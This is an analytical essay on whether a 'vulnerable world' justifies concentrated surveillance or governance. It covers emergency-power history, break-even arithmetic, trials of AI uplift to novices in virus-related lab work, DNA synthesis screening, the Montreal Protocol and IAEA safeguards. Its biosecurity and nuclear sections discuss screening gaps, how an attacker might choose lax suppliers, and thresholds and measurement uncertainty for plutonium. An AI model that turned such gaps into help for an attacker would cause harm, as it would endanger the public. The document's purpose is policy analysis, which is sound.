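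Expiry dates don't always keep emergency powers temporary. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, renewed or replaced it for a quarter of a century, and then made many of its powers permanent. France ended its two-year state of emergency in 2017 after writing several of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney (2021), in *Autocratization by Decree*, examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode during a state of emergency than at other times. Some of this may be because leaders who already want more power are quicker to declare an emergency, or because the crisis itself weakens democracy. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that constitutions giving the executive more advantages in an emergency were associated with more deaths from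 natural disasters of similar severity. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. This finding is also indirect evidence against the assumption that concentrated power at least makes people safer.

Some limits have held, and governments have sometimes given powers up. Britain's wartime identity cards had spread from three official uses to 39 by 1950, but the government abolished them in 1952 after a motorist refused to show his and a court criticized the practice of demanding them. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired after two years, as Parliament had intended. In 2015 an American appeals court ruled that the National Security Agency's bulk collection of domestic phone records was unlawful, and Congress ended it. An official oversight board had already found no case in which the programme made a concrete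 difference to a counter-terrorism investigation of a threat to the United States.

Technical limits can be more reliable than promises. Singapore's government initially said it would use data from its Covid-19 tracing system only to trace contacts. In January 2021 it disclosed that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations, and it then passed a law restricting this to serious crimes. Apple and Google's system kept each person's list of contacts on their own phone, so the police had no central list to request.

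International inspectors can exceed their remit too. In January 1999 *The New York Times* reported that American spies had worked under cover in the United Nations teams looking for Iraq's banned weapons. Any state that must admit inspectors to its laboratories would have reason to worry about similar spying.

The public learned about some of these abuses through leaked files. In 1971 burglars stole files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and gave them to newspapers, which first exposed the Bureau's secret campaign against political groups. The full extent of the phone records programme became public in 2013 because a contractor, Edward Snowden, took classified documents. The FBI never caught the burglars, and Snowden was abroad before his employer understood what he had done. A system that recorded everyone all the time would probably have stopped both the burglars and Snowden.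 Past democracies could correct their intelligence agencies partly because the agencies could not see everything, so their record may lead us to overestimate how well a democracy could correct agencies with total surveillance.

### Building the system before the panic

Advocates of stronger policing can accept nearly all of this history and still argue for designing the system before a catastrophe. After one, people will demand protection, and frightened governments will design it badly. In 1942, after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. Britain passed its 1974 Prevention of Terrorism Act eight days after the Birmingham pub bombings, and President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. A system designed in calm times could have independent courts, a short list of violations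 and structured transparency from the beginning. It might also prevent the catastrophe that would have led to a worse system.

Building a preventive system early and waiting both carry a risk of tyranny, so they can be compared on that risk alone. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack this century, and a 30 per cent chance that the response to one would become a permanent tyranny. Waiting would then carry a 6 per cent risk of tyranny. If a well-designed system cut the chance of an attack to 2 per cent, the risk of tyranny from the response would fall to 0.6 per cent. Building early would reduce the total risk of tyranny if the chance of the system itself becoming a tyranny was below about 5.4 per cent over the century, or 1 in 1,800 each year.

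These numbers are invented, and changing them can easily reverse the answer. If an attack were a tenth as likely, the system's own risk would also have to be a tenth as high to give the same answer. The example also assumes that people wouldn't panic and expand the system if an attack happened anyway, though they probably would. An existing network of sensors would then be much quicker to misuse than one that still had to be built.

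Section 702 gives some support to each side. Congress wrote it almost seven years after the 2001 attacks and had a court supervise it, so it was more a considered design than a panicked reaction. The FBI still broke the rules on a large scale, but the rules gave the court something to enforce.

A reader of Caplan's post on Econlib argued that if a world government is coming anyway, it is better to design a democratic one with balanced powers than to wait for an empire to impose itself. The reader added that a world federation would have no foreign enemy for a would-be despot to use as an excuse. Another reader answered that governments already disregard their constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. The second reader's argument seems stronger. A despot can blame internal enemies just as well, and a world authority created to stop hidden mass murderers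 would always have such enemies to blame.

One of Tabarrok's critics suggests a more limited version, with unusually strong surveillance of particular activities only during a dangerous period, until better protection is available. The surveillance would not become permanent, provided that somebody could end it. The history of emergency powers suggests giving that decision to people outside the system and making the powers lapse unless those people renew them. Governments could also agree on the courts, limits and expiry dates now, and leave most of the sensors unbuilt. That would guard against a badly designed response to a disaster, but it would not help if, as Bostrom fears, the first disaster came before anyone could build the sensors.

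Caplan grants that a slight chance of totalitarianism would be worth accepting if drastic measures were the only way to avoid certain doom, but he doubts that such situations are common. He argues that few problems of the twentieth century turned out to be as intolerable as they had seemed, and that countries that "did nothing" about poverty often grew rich, while people starved in some that waged total war on it. That is a good reason to distrust people who demand sweeping powers. But governments had decades to notice that a policy on poverty was failing, and they would not have that long with a pathogen that spreads in weeks.

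## How vulnerable the world would have to be for the answer to change

Caplan's doubts about drastic measures and Bostrom's case for them both depend on how large the danger is. If a catastrophic attack is very unlikely, hardly anyone should risk tyranny to prevent it. If an attack is more likely than not each year, most people would probably accept a great deal of policing. The answer changes somewhere in between, and simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of where.

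### The arithmetic of rare attackers

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose again that there are 8,000 undeterrable attackers, or one in a million of the world's population. If 1 per cent of people have access to the means of causing a catastrophe, so do 80 of the attackers. If each of the 80 makes one attempt a year, and 1 per cent of attempts succeed, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.8 a year.

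If there are many independent attempts, each with a small chance of success, an average of 0.8 catastrophes a year means about a 55 per cent chance of at least one in any given year. The chance is lower than 80 per cent because some years would have two or more. It is calculated as 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of catastrophes a year and e is about 2.718.

| Change to the example | Expected catastrophes a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
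|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 55% |
| Half as many attackers | 0.4 | 33% |
| Police stop 99% of attempts | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| Police stop 99.9% of attempts | 0.0008 | 0.08% |
| Only 1,000 ordinary people have the means | 0.00001 | 0.001% |

To bring the risk down to 0.1 per cent a year, the police would have to stop about 99.9 per cent of attempts, missing only one in 800. If they stopped 99 per cent, there would still be a 55 per cent chance of catastrophe over a century.

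Restricting access works far better. If only 1,000 ordinary people had access, the expected number of attackers among them would be 0.001, so there would be one catastrophe every 100,000 years on average. The police would not need to watch everyone else.

In the example, halving the number of attackers cuts the yearly risk by two-fifths. This is much more than the 5 or 10 per cent that Bostrom expects because the example, unlike his estimate, assumes that the weapon is known.

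The figure for 1,000 people is too low, however, because people who work with dangerous materials are not a random sample of humanity. Some attackers would take up the work to gain access, and a few people who already have access may become attackers, as the FBI concluded Bruce Ivins had. Insiders are also more skilled than most people. If one in 1,000 of them were an attacker and a tenth of their attempts succeeded, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.1 a year, 10,000 times the earlier figure.

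Bostrom thinks closer screening of applicants to certain laboratories could make a real difference while a new technology is still hard to use, a stage that might last several years. But he notes that an attacker could look for a country with laxer checks. Existing rules also focus on samples of dangerous organisms, although information and technology are increasingly the main concern.

Attempts may not be independent either. A 1 per cent success rate could mean a 1 per cent chance that a published recipe works at all. In that case all 80 attackers would succeed or all would fail. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 per cent instead of 55, and it would not recur every year, since a recipe that doesn't work this year won't work next year. But if the recipe did work, there would be 80 catastrophes. Imitation has a similar effect, because a successful attack would give other people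 the idea.

The number of attackers may also depend on how governments behave. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković warns against treating attackers as a fixed group. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of them, and that even well-intentioned surveillance could radicalize more people. The effect is named after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death.

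The idea is plausible, though a novel isn't evidence for it. If monitoring doubled the number of attackers, the police would have to stop 99.94 per cent of attempts to reach the same yearly risk of 0.1 per cent. But if nobody knows how powerful the weapon will be, as Bostrom assumes, even doubling the number of attackers would make little difference.

### A break-even test

Concentrating power is worthwhile if

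c × C > t × T + d

Here c is the reduction in the yearly risk of catastrophe, and C is the loss if one happens. Likewise, t is the increase in the yearly risk of lasting tyranny, and T is the loss from such a tyranny. The last term, d, is the daily loss of liberty added up over a year, which people bear even if nothing goes wrong.

The numbers in this example are again invented. Suppose a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 points and a lasting tyranny as a loss of 300, because tyranny could harm many generations. Suppose also that the new powers remove 90 per cent of the risk of catastrophe, add a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of tyranny, and cause a loss of 0.2 points a year in everyday liberty.

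| | Baseline risk of 0.1% a year | Baseline risk of 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe risk removed | 0.09% | 4.5% |
| Benefit in points | 0.09 | 4.5 |
| Cost of added tyranny risk | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Daily cost in liberty, over a year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Benefit minus costs | −0.41 | +4.0 |

If the baseline risk of catastrophe were 0.1 per cent a year, the powers would not be worth having even if they carried no risk of tyranny, because their everyday harm alone would exceed their benefit. At 5 per cent, the benefit would be nine times the total harm, and the powers would stay worthwhile unless they added more than about 1.4 per cent a year to the risk of tyranny. The benefit and the total harm are equal at a baseline of about 0.56 per cent, or one catastrophe every 180 years.

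People with different values would draw this line elsewhere. Someone who agrees with Pettit about domination might count permanent surveillance as a loss of 5 points a year, and would then reject the powers even at a baseline of 5 per cent. Huemer would probably put the loss from a catastrophe far above 100 points, since extinction would prevent trillions of future lives. But a permanent tyranny would harm those future people too. At the lower baseline, the powers increase the risk of tyranny slightly more than they reduce the risk of catastrophe. Giving both outcomes more weight therefore doesn't strengthen the case for the powers, unless the tyranny would be clearly less bad than the catastrophe.

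Concentrated power should also be compared with the best smaller remedy rather than with doing nothing. Suppose licensing, clean air and vaccines could cut a 5 per cent risk to 0.25 per cent. Concentrated power could then remove only another 0.225 percentage points, which is less than the 0.5 points of harm it would do. In this example, smaller remedies that remove about 89 per cent of the risk are enough to reverse the answer.

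Nobody knows the baseline. If it is either 0.1 or 5 per cent, the powers become worthwhile on average once the chance of the higher figure exceeds about 9 per cent. This fits Bostrom's view that even an uncertain hypothesis can be a considerable reason for stronger policing. But the uncertainty also makes research into the size of the risk very valuable, because a society that learned the lower figure was correct could avoid building the system.

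### The conditions that leave no smaller remedy

Six conditions must all hold for the risk to stay high after people have tried every less drastic remedy. If any of them fails, such a remedy becomes possible.

| Condition | What can work if it does not hold |
|---|---|
| The attack is cheap and needs little skill | Investigating the few groups with enough money and experts |
| There is no affordable defence | Paying for the defence |
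| There is no choke point | Licensing and monitoring a few suppliers |
| Some attackers are undeterrable | Tracing attacks and punishing those responsible |
| Warning is short | Agreeing on laws and plans now, and building the system only if the danger appears |
| The danger lasts a long time | Temporary powers, or a pause in the research until a defence is ready |

These conditions can hold to different degrees. A choke point may slow attackers without stopping them, and a defence may protect only rich countries. Bostrom mentions a milder alternative to locking up people on weak suspicion: denying them the equipment and materials needed for an attack. This requires something close to a choke point, but it would do much less harm to innocent suspects.

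The length of the danger matters mainly because powers tend to outlast it. Suppose the baseline is 5 per cent a year for only five years, until a vaccine or some other defence arrives. The powers in the earlier example would bring a benefit of 22.5 points over those years and do 2.5 points of harm. But if nobody dismantled them for 50 years, the harm would reach 25 points, and people would have been better off without them. Whether the powers are worth granting can therefore depend on having an expiry date that works.

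If each of the six conditions had an independent 50 per cent chance of holding for a given dangerous technology, all six would hold for only one technology in 64. But if people invented 50 such technologies, there would be a more than even chance that at least one would meet all six. The conditions aren't independent, and the 50 per cent is arbitrary, but the example shows how someone can doubt that any particular technology will be a black ball and still worry about invention in general.

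### Standby surveillance and the problem of timing

Bostrom thinks there could be very little warning. In his example, a laboratory publishes a result in a leading journal, and a blogger looking for readers explains how anyone could use it for mass destruction. The authorities might then have only days or hours to respond. A reliable monitoring system would take many years to build, plus the time needed to win political support.

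International agreement could take even longer. During the Cold War, all sides accepted that a nuclear war could happen, and getting rid of most nuclear weapons could have saved more than US$10 trillion. Even so, decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom adds that for some dangers a clear public warning might never come, because people could deny the threat or a full explanation would spread the knowledge needed to cause the harm.

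Keeping a surveillance system on standby is a possible answer. In the break-even test, this reduces the everyday loss of liberty but leaves much of the added risk of tyranny. The term "turnkey totalitarianism" fits this risk because anyone who gained control of the government could switch the system on.

Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that officials can activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years. But the cameras would be hard to remove, and someone might eventually use them against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement.

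Two variations would change who bears the risk. In one, only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" would have to wear the tags. This would leave most people alone, but a government could easily add its critics to the list. In the other, software sends an anonymized video of anything suspicious to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the full version only if at least ten of them vote to investigate. This seems better, because an aspiring dictator would first have to remove the citizens from the process, and the citizens might notice.

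Bostrom argues that even if a standby system made totalitarianism somewhat more likely overall, the protection might be worth it. By the break-even test, he is right if the risk of catastrophe is high enough. But the system would also have to work the first time anyone needs it, which is hard to ensure when people hardly ever use it.

In the original example, the police could miss only one attempt in 800. To be 95 per cent confident that a system was this good, its operators would have to see it catch about 2,400 attempts in a row. There would be no real attempts before the technology existed, so they would have to hire people to play the attackers, who could not realistically imitate the use of a weapon that had not been invented. Software that had never watched the whole population would probably also raise far too many false alarms on its first day. Testing the system properly would mean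 running it a lot, which would bring back most of the everyday burden that standby was supposed to avoid.

Standby powers over things would be less dangerous than standby powers over people. Governments could prepare to stop the sale of particular laboratory supplies within hours, much as Buterin proposes to shut down AI chips. This power would be hard to turn against an individual critic, and it could give people time to develop a defence. It would be useless, though, if everyone already had the ingredients at home.

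### How close the present world is

The historical record rules out the most extreme version of the example for the technology of the recent past. If the expected number of catastrophes had been 0.8 a year since Aum Shinrikyo's subway attack in 1995, the chance of getting through 31 years without one would have been about one in 60 billion. But if the risk had been 5 per cent a year, the chance would still have been 20 per cent. The record is therefore only weak evidence against a 5 per cent risk, and it isn't evidence about weapons that no one has invented yet.

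The cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more resources than most private attackers would. It had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and assets estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. Its nerve gas killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway, and its attempts at biological attacks apparently killed nobody. Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths is about 90 million times the subway toll.

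Danzig and colleagues (2011) interviewed imprisoned members of the cult for their report *Aum Shinrikyo*, and they stress how hard it was for the cult to acquire practical skills. But they compare such groups to Russian roulette, in which a run of harmless results doesn't make the next one safe. A group with better judgement might have done much more damage with the same money.

The case also suggests that ordinary policing could have been much better. The cult had already released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, eventually killing eight people, and the police at first suspected a local resident. A competent investigation of the cult might have prevented the Tokyo attack without any surveillance of the general public.

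The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger from small groups is growing at all. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published on Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or anything else. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people now than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons on an index of theoretical lethality. The lethality of the deadliest weapons rose enormously up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle was about as lethal per dollar as a nuclear weapon, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

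Some of the worst attacks by individuals fit this picture. The co-pilot who deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner in 2015 killed 149 other people with technology that did not exist 2,000 years ago. But the arsonist who killed 192 people in the South Korean city of Daegu in 2003 used a method that was already available in ancient times.

Cost per death can be misleading because, as one of Hanson's readers pointed out, someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay what it cost to build. More importantly, a flat trend is compatible with the vulnerable world hypothesis. In the "easy nukes" scenario, the damage done by individuals would show no trend until somebody discovered an easy way to build a nuclear weapon. Hanson therefore has a strong argument against the claim that the world is steadily becoming more vulnerable, but not against Bostrom, who claims only that the world might suddenly turn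 out to be vulnerable.

Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. It may be very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against an equally unlikely one that calls for less. The break-even test doesn't solve this problem, because its most important inputs are the small probabilities that people are bad at estimating.

### Can AI turn novices into capable attackers?

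The best direct evidence on whether dangerous skills are spreading comes from experiments on AI assistance. By early 2025, AI systems were outscoring specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by a researcher at METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI. But it was still unclear whether such systems could help novices do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

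*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomized trial. (LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind AI chatbots.) The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants had to work out for themselves how to complete tasks that together resemble reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best AI models of the time, with the safety filters switched off.

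Only nine people completed the three core tasks, 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet group. That difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

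So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. In some ways the conditions were easier than an attacker's would be. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks and better tools. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

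The models are also out of date, and a newer analysis suggests that this matters. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), produced for the biosecurity organization SecureBio in collaboration with RAND, examines the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. According to the newer analysis, only 29 of them had a plan that could have worked, and the AI had often given the others bad advice. Twelve people succeeded, which is 21 per cent of 56 but 41 per cent of 29. Lack of manual skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it first seemed, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the AI's mistakes.

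This is a good reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial, but it doesn't replace one. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small experiment in which novices used either Reflection's model or a competitor's to plan how to reconstruct a virus. The participants had no access to a laboratory, and the results were not statistically significant. Reflection says it is at an early stage of laboratory trials for more capable models.

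AI clearly helps much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. (The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself increased by a factor of about three and a half.) Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

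The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records, what the trial implied for the risk of a pandemic. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the typical respondent had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed. Respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did US$1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3 per cent to 0.2 per cent after they learned the results.

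An outbreak that killed 100,000 people would be 12,000 times smaller than Bostrom's threshold, and the estimates include laboratory accidents. The risk of a deliberate attack at his threshold should therefore be much lower than 0.2 per cent a year, and well below the 0.56 per cent at which the answer changes in the break-even example. The forecasters' median estimate for the outbreak rose to 0.7 per cent when they were asked to suppose that a new trial had found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5 to 25 per cent, and to 1.3 per cent if half the novices succeeded.

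These estimates are opinions, and they varied a lot. Before the results came out, the middle half ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200. They also cover one type of hazard in one year, so they don't measure the chance that some other black ball will appear later. But they are the closest thing to a real baseline for the break-even test, and they don't support treating a 5 per cent yearly risk as normal today.

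### Whether people can foresee the danger and outgrow it

The urn metaphor makes the future look worse than it may be, because it implies that nobody can know anything about an invention before drawing it. Ćirković objects that engineers develop each new device in steps from existing ones, so it should be possible to map how technologies depend on one another, like the "tech trees" in computer games, and mark the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. He compares Bostrom's pessimism about restricting technology to that of a car owner who despairs of fixing a breakdown because a car has thousands of parts, when a good mechanic would know where to look.

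Bostrom partly agrees. He suggests imagining that the balls have different textures, which give a clue to their colour, and that elastic bands connect some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along. A good map of these clues and connections would give more warning, which might make a standby system unnecessary. But it would also guide attackers, and Bostrom notes that research into risks can increase them by producing dangerous information. Whoever held the most detailed map would have to keep it secret, which would concentrate a small amount of power in their hands.

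Foresight would help most if the danger turned out to be temporary. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) argue that in several areas, including some kinds of cyberattack, greater investment by both attackers and defenders helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and attackers and defenders are equally good at finding them. Defenders repair every flaw they find, so attackers can exploit only the flaws that defenders missed. If each side independently finds 10 per cent of the flaws, attackers can exploit about nine (10 per cent of the 90 that defenders missed). If each side finds half, attackers can exploit about 25. At 90 per cent the number falls back to about nine, and at 99 per cent to about one. Better tools for both sides therefore increase the danger until each side finds half the flaws,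 and reduce it after that.

This works because the program has a limited number of flaws and a repair lasts. In biology, attackers may be able to keep making new pathogens, so only general defences such as clean air come close to a lasting repair. Nothing comparable exists yet against a large nuclear arsenal.

*Existential Risk and Growth*, by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), argues that if there is a dangerous period, it may be better to get through it quickly. Suppose the risk depends on the current level of technology and is 1 per cent a year at a dangerous stage. The total risk is about 39 per cent if the stage lasts 50 years, but about 22 per cent if progress is twice as fast and the stage lasts 25 years. The paper adds that richer societies should be willing to spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have a better future to protect.

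The argument is much weaker if each new invention carries a risk of its own. Fifty inventions with a 1 per cent risk each would carry a total risk of 39 per cent whether people made them over 50 years or 25. The argument also assumes that governments respond sensibly as the danger grows. Faster progress could shorten the time needed to develop a vaccine or a filter, but probably not the time needed to negotiate a treaty or set up an independent court. If safety depends on those institutions, speeding up technology could bring on the dangerous period before they are ready.

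## How much power each kind of hazard calls for

Depending on the hazard, the institutions that would have to be in place beforehand could hold very different amounts of power. It may be enough for laboratory suppliers to check their customers, or a world authority might have to watch everybody. Both arrangements concentrate power, but someone can reasonably want the first while dreading the second.

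### Five dimensions of concentration

At least five things determine how concentrated a power is:

1. The matters it covers, from a single chemical to everything people do.
2. The territory, from one town to the whole planet.
3. The depth of intrusion. An inspector may read a factory's yearly totals or watch its workers at home.
4. The number of hands, meaning how many independent people or bodies must agree before anyone can use the power.
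5. The duration, from a few weeks to forever.

Territory alone is a poor guide to how much liberty people lose, though people who worry about world government usually have territory in mind. The Universal Postal Union has 192 member countries and has set rules for international mail since 1874, but few people fear it because it deals only with mail. The North Korean government rules about 0.3 per cent of humanity and controls almost everything its subjects do.

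Even deep intrusion may be tolerable if it affects few people. For example, governments could agree to put cameras in every laboratory that handles the deadliest pathogens. Only a few dozen such laboratories exist, and people who disliked the cameras could work somewhere else.

The more deeply a body intrudes into private life, the more easily it can exceed its remit. An agency with a camera in every home would need only new instructions to start watching for something else, while an office that adds up tonnes of a chemical would need new staff, new equipment and probably a new law before it could read private letters.

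### The powers that Bostrom's argument supports

Bostrom's argument supports a narrower set of powers than the term "world government" suggests. In policing, he wants states to be able to suppress, with extreme reliability, acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. In global governance, he wants institutions that can settle conflicts between states when failure would devastate civilization. These institutions would need to make states cooperate only on preventing wars between great powers, stopping races to build weapons of mass destruction, regulating potentially devastating technologies and managing the very worst environmental problems.

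The majority test is weaker protection than it looks. In a country of 100 million people, 99 per cent could strongly condemn a religion that has a million followers. Citizens would be much safer with a second test requiring that the forbidden act could itself contribute to a catastrophe. Bostrom's argument gives no reason to suppress anything else, but cameras that can be used to detect someone building a bomb can also be used to detect someone praying.

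Bostrom is much less strict about how many actors hold this power. He writes that, as far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, one superpower could in theory be enough if it became so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. The powers also would not have to work only through fully legitimate means. He is describing what could stabilize a vulnerable world, not recommending it. But his argument restricts what the power is for and leaves open who holds it, which matters at least as much to people who care about domination.

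### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want, though some laboratories make their own with a benchtop machine. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call this trade an outstanding choke point. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of known dangers. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

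Until recently, screening of DNA orders in the United States was mostly voluntary. Gammack, who wrote *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, is an executive of a DNA company that wants Congress to regulate it. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a company that screens may lose orders to a competitor that doesn't.

The government's own rules have not lasted long either. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the first federal guidance, in 2010, was voluntary. An executive order later made screening a condition of federal funding, and another order in 2025 overrode it. Unlike emergency powers, which tend to outlast their purpose, rules that impose a small burden on an industry and give everyone a little protection can easily disappear.

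On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organization, explains the rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, and keep records for at least eight years. Except for limited offline use, new benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorized. This resembles the suggestion by Huemer's reader that governments should monitor dangerous machines instead of people.

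Most researchers will notice little more than an occasional delay, but the penalties for violations are severe. A violator can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The FBI will also receive reports of flagged orders, some of them about innocent people.

The largest gap is that the policy applies only to recipients of federal money, so it covers a university virologist but not a company, a privately funded laboratory or a self-funded cult. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes American experts who welcome the policy but say that it applies only in the United States, that it does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that NIST may not get enough money to enforce it. One of them, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, calls screening only one of many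 tools and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

Congress could close the first gap. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make all gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers (The National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). The House has a similar bill, and NTI wants Congress to combine the two and pass them early in its next term.

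Britain published screening guidance in 2024. King's College London's *britains biological security strategy*, which comments on a government report of July 2026, still describes the guidance as voluntary. Ministers are considering an amendment to existing law that would require screening, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. Sellers of risky sequences and machines would have to check that their customers had a legitimate need for them. The European Parliament and the member states have to approve the act before it becomes binding.

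Screening may spread without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies may adopt American standards to sell to American customers. That would be a very mild form of the dominance Bostrom mentions, since one country's government would in effect write the rules for everyone.

Even meeting the proposed targets for screening would leave a considerable risk. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80 per cent of companies to screen by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognize dangerous orders in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of companies screened and 90 per cent of those recognized a particular dangerous order, an attacker who chose a company at random would have a 28 per cent chance of getting the order through (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). An attacker who knew which companies did not screen could use one of them, so Monrad and colleagues also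 want attackers to remain unsure which companies are lax. But this would make it harder for the public to put pressure on those companies.

Screening that fails 28 per cent of the time falls far short of the roughly 99.9 per cent success rate that the police needed in the earlier example of 80 attackers. But an attacker who gets the DNA still has many difficult steps ahead, and screening restricts hardly anyone's liberty, so it would be worth having even if it stopped only half of all attempts.

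### A worldwide treaty on a few chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used to cool refrigerators and propel hairspray, destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. People who bought hairspray meant no harm, and nobody could prevent the damage alone, so the problem had the structure of Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability. Simulations by Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues in 2009 suggested that, without controls, about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065.

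Every member of the United Nations is now a party to the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Governments limit the production and import of about 100 substances on an agreed schedule and report the totals each year. They also restrict trade in these substances with countries outside the treaty, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join, and richer countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones comply. Together they have eliminated about 99 per cent of the substances the treaty was meant to phase out.

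States did give up some sovereignty. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on a substance the treaty already controls, and the decision binds the countries that voted against it. The controls fall on chemical producers and traders, and most people only had to buy a different refrigerator, so very few have noticed any loss of liberty.

Verification has not required much intrusion. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and his colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Scientists later used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, without entering any factories there. The Chinese government cracked down on the violations, and emissions fell again.

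The Montreal Protocol had unusual advantages. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and they could sell substitutes instead. Violations also did their damage slowly, so there was time to find and correct them. Greenhouse gases do their damage slowly too, but they lack the other two advantages, since almost every business burns fossil fuels or depends on one that does. A similar treaty for an engineered pathogen would be too slow, because a single violation might cause a catastrophe.

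### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looks for signs that a government is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Each government declares what material it has, and the agency's inspectors check the declaration against their own measurements. They use seals and cameras to detect any movement of material between visits.

The agency concentrates on what it calls a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country could make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium it is the amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Some critics think these thresholds are too high, since the Nagasaki bomb used only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

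Small measurement errors matter at large plants. Japan built its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from spent fuel. If inspectors could measure that flow only to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms a year, or ten significant quantities. Cameras and seals reduce the problem, but it would be simpler to have very few such plants, or none.

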